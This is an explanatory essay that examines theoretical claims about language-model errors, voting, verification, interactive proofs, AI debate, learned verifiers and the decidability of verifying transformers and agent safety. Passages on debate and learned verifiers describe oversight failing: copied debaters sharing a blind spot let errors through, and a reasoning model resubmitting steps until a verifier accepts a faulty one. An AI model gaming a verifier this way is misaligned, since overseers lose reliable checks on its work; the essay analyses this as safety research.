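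Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least about the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once. This share estimates how often the next question will be about someone who isn't in the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. The full formula also subtracts some terms. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, these lower the guaranteed minimum from 20 to about 19 percent. With 100,000 examples, they exceed 20 percent, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

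A model that abstains is also not guaranteed to make errors. One that always writes "I don't know" makes none, but it is badly calibrated if the training text usually gives an answer, so δ is large and cancels the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that errors are inevitable for all language models and limit it to base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else.

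"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the hallucinations of finished assistants partly to how developers grade them. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent sure.

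This is a claim about incentives, and it doesn't imply a minimum error rate for assistants. The theorem supports one only for calibrated base models. It would be a mistake to cite the theorem as a limit of transformers, because it would apply equally to any other kind of model trained to match the same text.

### Errors that multiply

A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made this kind of argument in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

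The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Suppose instead that the system tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. A step now goes wrong only if at least two of the three tries do, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps correctly rises to 99.7 percent.

That figure requires the three tries to fail independently. A different model might always get one kind of step wrong. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that kind, the model's average accuracy is also 99.9 percent, and it also completes 1,000 steps without an error 37 percent of the time. But voting doesn't help it, because all three tries at such a step give the same wrong answer.

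In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps to show how small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If p is the accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 69 steps at 99 percent, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. The improvement from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would barely show on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the task a model can complete half the time ten times longer.

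### Long tasks in practice

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

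Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained more or fewer errors. More errors in the history made the model less accurate at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of mistakes. Models trained to reason in writing before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. The multiplication argument assumes a constant error rate, so it is too optimistic for models whose earlier errors make later ones more likely. The assumption is more realistic for reasoning models.

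In another test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. The table gives the largest count at which they were right at least 80 percent of the time. The last column gives the constant error rate that would produce this result.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

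Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested managed no more than six steps. In preliminary tests, taking a majority vote over several attempts only slightly increased the length of the task that models could complete.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to choose each step separately in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier tests had found that reasoning models could solve it with five or six disks but failed with more. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The voting system made all of them correctly, using a fairly small model that did not write out long reasoning.

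Each call gave the model only the current position, so it never saw earlier mistakes. The model had to return one move and the resulting position. For each step, the system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all wrong samples agree on one alternative, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model that is right 99 percent of the time.

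| Lead required (k) | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^−4,577 |
| 2 | about 10^−47 |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 98.9% |

By the same formula, voting can also make errors more likely. If each sample has only a 40 percent chance of giving the right answer, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing that answer to 23 percent. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require steps so small that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Their system also discards badly formatted responses, because a formatting mistake can be a sign of faulty reasoning, and such failures may recur across samples.

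The run disproves the claim that a model with a persistent error rate cannot complete a very long task. But it depended on a puzzle with a known division into small steps that each require only the current position. *LEAD* (2026), whose title refers to a "no-recovery bottleneck" in long reasoning, uses isolated steps as a baseline for the Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. When steps are isolated, each call receives only the current position, so it has no record that could reveal an earlier wrong move.

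### The same question several times

How well voting works outside such puzzles depends on whether a model that fails once would succeed on another try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

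The third column of the table shows what this chance would be if all 16 tries failed independently at the model's average rate.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right, if independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

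The models do much better than independence predicts because their failures cluster on particular questions. Failures cluster mainly across repeated tries at one question and much less across the four questions in a group. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon gets all four tries at a question right 93.8 percent of the time. If the four questions in a group were independent, it would get every try at all four right 77.4 percent of the time (0.938⁴), close to the measured 80.5 percent.

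This clustering limits what voting can achieve. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2 percent of single tries wrong and fails all four of four tries 2.1 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among four answers would gain almost nothing. If its failures were independent, all four tries would fail only about twice in ten million cases. Weaker models gain more. GPT-6 Luna is right on 74.8 percent of single tries and at least once in four tries on 85.4 percent. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-try score comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

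Combining models from different companies may not solve the problem either. On one question about spatial arrangement, 15 of the 18 models failed at least once, and 78 of the 108 answers were wrong.

These percentages don't measure how often the models make errors in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and they removed those that people found hard. People without tools still got only 90.8 percent of the original questions right, and the researchers did not test whether people could answer correctly all 16 times. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, which has no evident connection to the limits on sequential computation.

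More written reasoning helped where those limits might matter. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right on 55 percent of the mathematics and rule-following groups with little reasoning, and on 97.5 percent with much more. On the vision groups, the figure rose only from 67 to 70 percent.

Multiplying error rates may therefore be a fair first estimate for a long task with different steps, but the usual formula for repeated votes can be far too optimistic. A developer who wants to rely on voting needs to know how often the model repeats the same wrong answer, which its average accuracy does not measure.

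## Judge a claim that language models cannot check work

When a model repeats the same wrong answer, asking again doesn't help, so a developer may have a second model check its work. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that this cannot work for tasks beyond a certain complexity, because language models can neither carry out such tasks nor verify the results.

### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

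The argument starts from the number of operations in a forward pass. Attention compares every position with every other, so Sikka and Sikka estimate that a prompt of N tokens with vectors of d numbers takes about N²·d operations, whatever its content. They report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is a question about renewable energy or an equation to solve.

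Some tasks take more steps than that. The time hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) guarantees that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. For instance, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n². Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher". They argue that an agent built on such a model can't reliably check the work either, because checking generally takes at least as many steps as the task. Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem. They write that to confirm a claimed route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with about 10^17 others.

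Sikka and Sikka accept that several language models together can do more than one, and they mention systems that pair a model with more rigorous methods. They are right that a machine can't finish a task that takes more steps than it performs. The doubtful parts of their argument are how they decide which tasks are too long and how many steps they allow the model.

### Which tasks are too long

The proof of the time hierarchy theorem constructs a hard problem by diagonalization, the technique that Xu and colleagues use for hallucination. An example is the question "Does this program, run on its own text, answer no within n² steps?", where n is the length of the program. No program can always answer this correctly within n² steps, because when asked about itself it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no. A somewhat slower program can answer by running the given program for n²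 steps and checking its answer. The theorem therefore shows that hard problems exist, but not that multiplying matrices or planning a route is one of them. Showing that would take a separate proof for each task, and such proofs are rare.

Sikka and Sikka give matrix multiplication as an example, since the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. But Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and OpenAI's proof puts the exponent at 9/4. The example also fails by Sikka and Sikka's own formula, because the prompt has to contain the matrices. Two n-by-n matrices have 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n² and the limit of N²·d operations is at least 4n⁴·d, which grows faster than n³. For n = 100, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, while the small Llama model, with d = 3,072, would have a limit of more than a trillion operations. The TC0 bound doesn't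 exclude the task either, since constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply matrices.

Another example asks for every string of k tokens that can be formed from a set of n tokens. There are n^k of them, so any machine needs at least that many steps to write them all. Sikka and Sikka add that a model can't work out how many there are either. But you can calculate the number without listing the strings. With two tokens and strings of length 20, it is 2^20, or 1,048,576.

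They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, without properly carrying out the computation, so even a perfect test score would not refute the theorem.

### One token and many tokens

The formula N²·d describes one forward pass, which produces one token, and is rough even for that. With 17 tokens it gives less than a million operations, about 100,000 times too few. Nearly all of the 109 billion operations come from using each of the model's 3.2 billion weights for two operations per token. The same model would perform more than 6 × 10^14 operations to write 100,000 tokens.

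A transformer can get past the limit on a single pass by writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, so for any task that a Turing machine solves in n³ steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about n³ tokens.

Sikka and Sikka anticipated this objection. They say that, intuitively, they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit, and they give two reasons. The first is that the same basic operation produces every token, and a single step of the task may need more computation than that operation provides. But one can always break an algorithm into smaller steps, as the Turing machine simulation does with one token per move.

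Sikka and Sikka's other reason is that reasoning budgets are far smaller than many tasks require. They cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi. They are right about the budgets, and Merrill and Sabharwal also remark that running polynomially many forward passes of a large transformer is probably intractable in practice. But a developer can raise the budget or divide the work differently. Meyerson and colleagues' system later completed the 20-disk version of the puzzle by giving each move to separate model calls.

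The time hierarchy theorem limits what a transformer can compute when the number of tokens it may write is capped. In roughly n² steps, an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that writes at most n tokens. Some problems that take about n³ steps therefore can't be solved by any such transformer, whatever its weights. If the cap is n² tokens, the same holds for some problems that take about n⁵ steps. Unlike the limits based on TC0, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, but it doesn't identify an everyday task that such a transformer can't do.

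### The shortest route through 20 cities

There are about 6 × 10^16 round trips through 20 cities, which Sikka and Sikka round to 10^17. They say a checker must go through all of them if it is not allowed to use precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. But an exact dynamic programming method from 1962 uses none of these and is far faster.

Suppose a traveller starts in city A, visits B and C in some order, and arrives in D. The order of B and C doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so a program can keep the shorter of the two partial routes and discard the other. It does this for every set of cities and every possible last city, starting with the smallest sets. For n cities this takes at most about n²·2^n steps, or 4 × 10^8 for 20 cities, which a laptop can do in seconds. The program then compares the length of the best route with that of the claimed one.

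A language model could not write out 4 × 10^8 steps within a context window of 256,000 tokens, but it could write the program in a few dozen lines and have an interpreter run it.

With 60 cities, dynamic programming would take about 4 × 10^21 steps. Other exact methods often succeed on much larger maps, because they can prove that whole groups of routes are too long without examining each route. In 2006, researchers used such methods to find a tour of 85,900 points and prove that no shorter one exists. No known method is fast on every map, and if P ≠ NP, none exists. This limit, like the one on large Sudoku puzzles, applies equally to human planners and ordinary route software. People and ordinary software also face the explosion in the number of states that Sikka and Sikka mention for checking hardware and software designs.

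### An answer alone and an answer with evidence

Sikka and Sikka write that verifying a task is often harder than doing it. This can't be true of a task with one right answer, because a checker can always solve the task and compare. It can be true when many answers are acceptable. For example, writing one program that does a job may be easy, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program meets its specification.

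If a checker sees only a yes or a no, checking is as hard as solving, because anyone who can tell whether "yes" is right knows the answer. The limit on transformers with a fixed token budget therefore also applies to such checkers with the same budget.

Some answers contain more evidence than that. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks a claimed matrix product C = AB using a random list x of zeros and ones. The checker multiplies B by x, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times x. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook product. If C is wrong, some entry of AB − C is not zero. Switching the entry of x that multiplies it between 0 and 1 changes that row of (AB − C)x, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. A wrong product therefore passes one test with a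 probability of at most one half. Twenty independent tests take about 60 million multiplications, and a wrong product passes all of them less than once in a million times.

So Sikka and Sikka's own example of a cubic-time task can be checked in quadratic time. Rothblum (2009) constructed checkers for many other functions, including matrix inversion, determinants and graph connectivity, in a doctoral thesis at MIT. These checkers use the untrusted program they are checking to do part of their own work.

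### Checking a transcript in one pass

If the solver also provides its working, the checker can examine all the steps at the same time. The table shows a running tally for the parity of 1011, with a mistake in the second entry. The third row applies the rule to each input bit and the written entry before it.

| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written entry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Entry required by the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
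| Match? | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |

The checker can check each column without waiting for the others, because the transcript already contains the previous entry. It must reject the transcript if even one column fails, because later entries can follow correctly from a wrong one. Here the last two entries do, so the final answer is wrong even though three of the four steps pass. If every column passes, the answer is right, because the first entry is right and each later one follows from the entry before it.

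A decoder can check in the same way whether a transcript matches what it would have written. Writing 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 forward passes in sequence. Once the text is complete, a single pass computes the model's next token at every position, and comparing these tokens with the text finds any departure. For a model with 96 layers, writing the text requires running 960,000 layers in sequence, while checking it requires 96 and a simple comparison. The total number of operations stays about the same, because checking still processes every position.

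A log-precision transformer can therefore check work in one pass that it probably could not do in one pass. It can't compose lists of five-object permutations of every length unless TC0 = NC1, but it can check a transcript that gives the arrangement after every permutation. Every problem in P can be checked this way, because a transcript of polynomial length is enough. A developer can use this when a safety filter must answer immediately. If a log of permission changes also records the user's rights after each change, the filter only has to check that each set of rights follows from the previous set and the change between them.

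Circuits without majority gates can check transcripts too. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2013) recounts the standard argument. The proof is a complete record of a machine's memory after each step of its computation. From one step to the next, only three symbols around the machine's head can differ, so a constant-depth circuit can check all the steps at once. For every problem in NP, this circuit has polynomial size.

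Beyersdorff and colleagues also studied constant-depth circuits whose gates take only two inputs, so that each output bit depends on a constant number of bits in the proof. These circuits are enough for proofs about parity and about lists of permutations, but not for proofs about majority. A forward pass can solve majority far more easily than it can compose permutations, so the difficulty of solving a problem doesn't reliably indicate the difficulty of checking a proof about it.

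### What a matching transcript leaves open

A transcript can follow its procedure correctly at every step and still end in a wrong answer, because the procedure may not solve the task or the input may be inaccurate. For example, if a permission log omits a change, every entry in the transcript can match the log and the final rights it lists for the user can still be wrong.

When a model checks its own transcript, it compares the transcript with what it would have written. A model that has learned a wrong rule will apply it again and approve the result. Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail the same question on every try, which suggests that this is a practical problem. The check can also flag correct work, because a model that picks its tokens partly at random can depart from the likeliest token without making a mistake.

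Even rigorous verification covers only what someone has specified. *Automation and Validation* (2025) describes collision avoidance software with a formal proof of correctness that assumed two objects fly at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The article notes that nobody would need collision avoidance software under such perfect conditions.

### Questioning a stronger prover

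Checking a transcript still requires reading all of it. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier instead asks a stronger prover random questions, chosen so that the verifier will probably catch a prover defending a false claim. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) presents such a protocol for a client that sends a computation to a server it doesn't trust.

The server claims that a large circuit produces a certain output. The client reduces this to a claim about the layer of gates below, then to one about the next layer, and so on down to the input, which the client can check directly. Both sides represent each layer by a polynomial, and the client tests the server's polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the client picks one of a million points at random, a false polynomial has a chance of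 at most 1 in 100,000 of escaping detection.

The client's running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input, times a factor that grows with the circuit's depth but only slowly with its size. The client therefore saves a lot of time on big, shallow computations but may save none on long sequential ones. It always accepts a correct claim and accepts a false one with a probability of at most one half, however powerful the server is. Repeating the protocol makes that probability as small as the client likes.

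Goldwasser and colleagues also cite a 2007 result showing that verifiers of constant depth can check answers to every problem in PSPACE, given random questions and enough communication. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is far larger than P. So a fixed number of sequential steps does not by itself prevent a machine from checking answers to very hard problems.

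The result doesn't supply a ready-made checker for language models. The verifier must follow an exact protocol, and training may not produce a model that does. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, even an honest prover is likely to need more than polynomial time. The protocol also requires a precise mathematical statement, so it can't be applied directly to a claim such as "this contract is fair."

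### Debate before a weak judge

Debate is an attempt to extend interactive proofs to questions that depend on human judgement. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides. If the defender lays out its work in steps, the opponent can point to the step it considers wrong, and the judge needs to examine only that step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that in several settings the number of human judgements can stay constant as the computation grows. A person checking a legal contract, for example, would read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. The honest debater also needs little more computation than solving the problem would take. They also covered human judgements that vary at random, and formalized the main theorem for that case in Lean, a language in which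 a computer checks every step of a proof.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one version of the protocol. The defender gives a probability for each successive bit of a computation. The opponent can stop the debate at any of these claims, and the verifier then settles that claim using sampled judgements. If the opponent never objects, the defender wins. The guarantee therefore depends on an opponent that can and will find mistakes. If the defender and opponent are copies of a model with a blind spot, they could let an error through.

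The theorems also cover different kinds of problem. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the original 2018 debate protocol works for debaters with unlimited computing power, while doubly-efficient debate works for limited debaters but on a narrower class of problems. A 2025 protocol extends the guarantees for limited debaters to a broader class, made up of problems that split recursively into smaller ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these formal analyses define correctness by human judgements, so they offer no protection if people judge the individual steps wrongly.

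The same paper reviews experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and takes questions from the judge. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that the gains from debate were smaller in later experiments with weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic. So debate can help a weak judge in practice, but these experiments don't show that the debaters meet the conditions of the theorems.

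### Verifiers that learn from examples

A developer can also train a model to recognize faulty reasoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked how many examples this takes. In their simplest setting, the learner sees solutions marked as correct or marked at the first wrong step. It then picks, from a finite set H of possible verifiers, one that makes no mistakes on these examples. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs

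(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ)) examples,

provided that H contains a perfect verifier. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1 percent and 99 percent confidence, that is about 1,840 examples. The proof is short. A candidate that errs on more than 1 percent of solutions is unlikely to get through so many examples without a mistake, and the logarithm accounts for a million candidates having the chance.

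For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the same formula gives more than a trillion examples. This is only a sufficient number, so such a network may well learn from fewer, but the formula provides no practical guarantee for a verifier of that size.

The guarantee also assumes that new solutions resemble the training examples. Balcan and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a reasoning model uses the verifier's feedback. If the verifier rejects a step, the model can replace it and try again until something passes. Suppose the verifier has an independent 1 percent chance of accepting each faulty solution. After 500 faulty attempts, there is a 99.3 percent chance that it has accepted at least one. A verifier that scores well on a fixed test set can therefore be unreliable when another model searches for solutions the verifier will accept.

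Balcan and colleagues define a stricter goal, a "trustable" verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the formula above still suffices when H is finite. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, their method accepts a solution only when every verifier consistent with the examples accepts it. This method never accepts a faulty solution, but the number of examples it needs grows with |H| rather than with its logarithm. With a million candidate verifiers, it would take about 7 billion examples to accept 99 percent of correct solutions on 99 percent of problems, with 99 percent confidence. A trustable verifier may also reject valid reasoning that its reference solutions don't contain.

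Their analysis includes a case in which checking is no easier than solving. Suppose each problem has exactly one approved solution, each step has few possible options, and the verifier rejects any departure from the solution immediately. One can then generate the solution by trying possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, then doing the same for each later step. A verifier that judges only completed solutions can't guide a search this way. For example, when a logical formula has exactly one satisfying assignment of true and false values, such a verifier can quickly check a proposed assignment, but finding the satisfying one is hard under a standard conjecture.

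### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a conventional program can check a proof. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and he published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

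A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities had established four things:

1. **The statement is right.** Experts had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
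3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, accepted it, and so did several independently written checkers.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

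None of these checks requires anyone to trust Claude or to know how it found the proof. The search took months of expert-guided work, while the kernel only had to confirm that each inference follows the rules. A flaw in the kernel could in principle let a false proof through, but the proof's error would have to exploit that flaw, and here it would have to get past several separately written programs. According to *Automation and Validation*, it is far more likely that people prove the wrong statement. That is why the communities carefully compared the two versions of the theorem.

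The certificate doesn't explain the proof. Rubinstein is writing a human-readable account with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page draft of November 22 still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove outright.

Torres reports that Ravi Vakil posted another proof of the same hypothesis that week, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Mathematicians still had to judge those reports themselves, whereas anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on Alpöge's code.

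## Judge a claim about formally verifying a transformer

Lean's check of Alpöge's proof covers one output of a model. Formally verifying the model would cover all its outputs in advance, by proving that no prompt leads to a forbidden one. Several theorems show that no algorithm can do this for all transformers, or that none can do it quickly. Some people conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system.

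### Does any input lead to this output?

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given transformer accepts any input at all, which they call satisfiability. This question is at the core of most verification tasks. For example, suppose a spam filter must never accept a message that contains a certain link. Adding a test for the link to the filter produces a combined model that accepts only counterexamples, which are messages that contain the link and get through the original filter. The filter obeys the rule exactly when the combined model accepts nothing.

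The theorems concern methods that are automatic, sound and complete. A sound method never approves a model that breaks the rule, and a complete one approves every model that obeys it. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their results don't exclude incomplete methods, which may fail to approve a model that obeys the rule.

The difficulty of deciding satisfiability depends on the transformer's type of attention, its numerical precision and the permitted input length. The table covers transformers that answer yes or no in one forward pass.

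| Attention and positions | Bits per number | Input length | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, averaging over ties, with a rich positional encoding | Unlimited, or proportional to log n | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two layers, no positional encoding | Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Hard, one position per head, with masks | Constant is enough | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
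| Softmax or hard, with a repeating positional encoding | Constant | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| The same, with any positional encoding | Constant | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Any computable encoder | Any | At most a given n | Decidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every transformer of that kind. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and EXPSPACE is the class of problems it can solve with exponential memory. The hardest problems in both classes provably can't be solved in polynomial time, so these results don't rest on a conjecture, unlike the limits based on TC0.

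### Why the question is so hard

Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle gives a set of tile types and rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The first row has one tile, and each later row has one more than the row before. An input string lists the tiles row by row, and a four-layer encoder works out each tile's row and column, compares it with its neighbours and accepts if the tiles follow the rules. The encoder therefore accepts some string exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because tiles can record the run of a Turing machine, with each row showing its tape at one moment. So transformers are hard to verify because they are good at checking transcripts of computations.

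This proof needs hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) settled it for models with unlimited precision. These softmax transformers can test whether the token counts in a string satisfy any given polynomial equation. For example, one could accept strings with x a's and y b's where x² = 2y² + 1, such as aaabb. Deciding whether such a model accepts any string would therefore again require solving Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do.

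The question becomes decidable with a constant number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that if an encoder with a repeating positional encoding accepts a very long string, it also accepts a shorter one made by cutting pieces out, because the model can distinguish only a finite number of situations. A search therefore needs to check only strings up to a length exponential in the size of the model.

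*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the search can be even longer for transformers with masks, which restrict attention to earlier or later positions. With a mask, a position can find the most recent separator before it and check that a counter has gone up by one. A small transformer can therefore accept only strings of the form 0000a#0001b#0010a#, continuing to 1111. Such a string has 96 symbols. With a 40-bit counter, the string would have about 46 trillion symbols, but the transformer would be only modestly larger.

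The model can also check the run of a machine with an exponentially long tape by comparing each entry with the one that had the same counter value in the previous round. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than 10^154 for n = 9. An equivalent finite automaton would need about as many states as the string has symbols. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete.

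Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether softmax transformers with fixed precision can be equally compact. They also suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters and would be easier to verify. They call the evidence mixed on whether training produces such counters.

### The row that describes a product

An input of 10^154 symbols does not fit in a context window of 256,000 tokens, so the last row of the table matters most for a product with that limit. Any problem with a length limit is decidable, because one can run the model on every permitted input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are about 10^1,280,000 inputs that fill the window.

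A faster method than trying every input might exist. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the model on it, so the search is in NP if we measure running time against the length limit itself. Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for model classes that include their idealized encoders, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure running time against the number of digits in the limit. So if P ≠ NP, no method is fast for every model and every limit. But NP-completeness doesn't mean that every instance is hard. The traveling salesman problem is also NP-hard, yet researchers have found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it is the shortest.

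### Rice's theorem

A second argument against verification starts from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete the customer database. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that runs P in isolation and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database exactly when P finishes, so checking it would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

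*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this construction to AI agents. In its example, an agent uses a computing device to run one program and, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. The argument requires a system that can run any program for as long as it takes, such as a transformer with unlimited written steps or a model connected to a computer with unlimited memory.

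A model with a fixed context window and no outside memory has only finitely many possible window contents, so a checker could in principle follow every run until it ends or repeats itself. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable if the context, the values and the running time are all bounded. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so checking safety can still take an impractical amount of computation. The claim in the title that agent safety "cannot be verified" is therefore too strong for the bounded agents the paper analyses.

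The same distinction holds for filters on a model's outputs. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible string, an error-free filter exists only for decidable rules. If the outputs have a maximum length, such a filter exists for every precisely defined rule, though finding or running it may be impractical. They also stress that their impossibility result does not set a minimum average error rate.

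### "So safety guarantees are impossible"

Rice's theorem shows that no single algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behavior for all programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from it that "any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable", where the word "a" makes the result sound like a claim about each individual system. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explicitly warns against reading the theorem that way. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that only prints "hello" never deletes a database. Amer and colleagues mention a much larger example, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness.

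*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that for any supposed verifier of AI models, one could build an adversarial model that it misjudges. This rules out a verifier that works for every model. But a developer who wants to verify a single model doesn't have to build the adversarial one.

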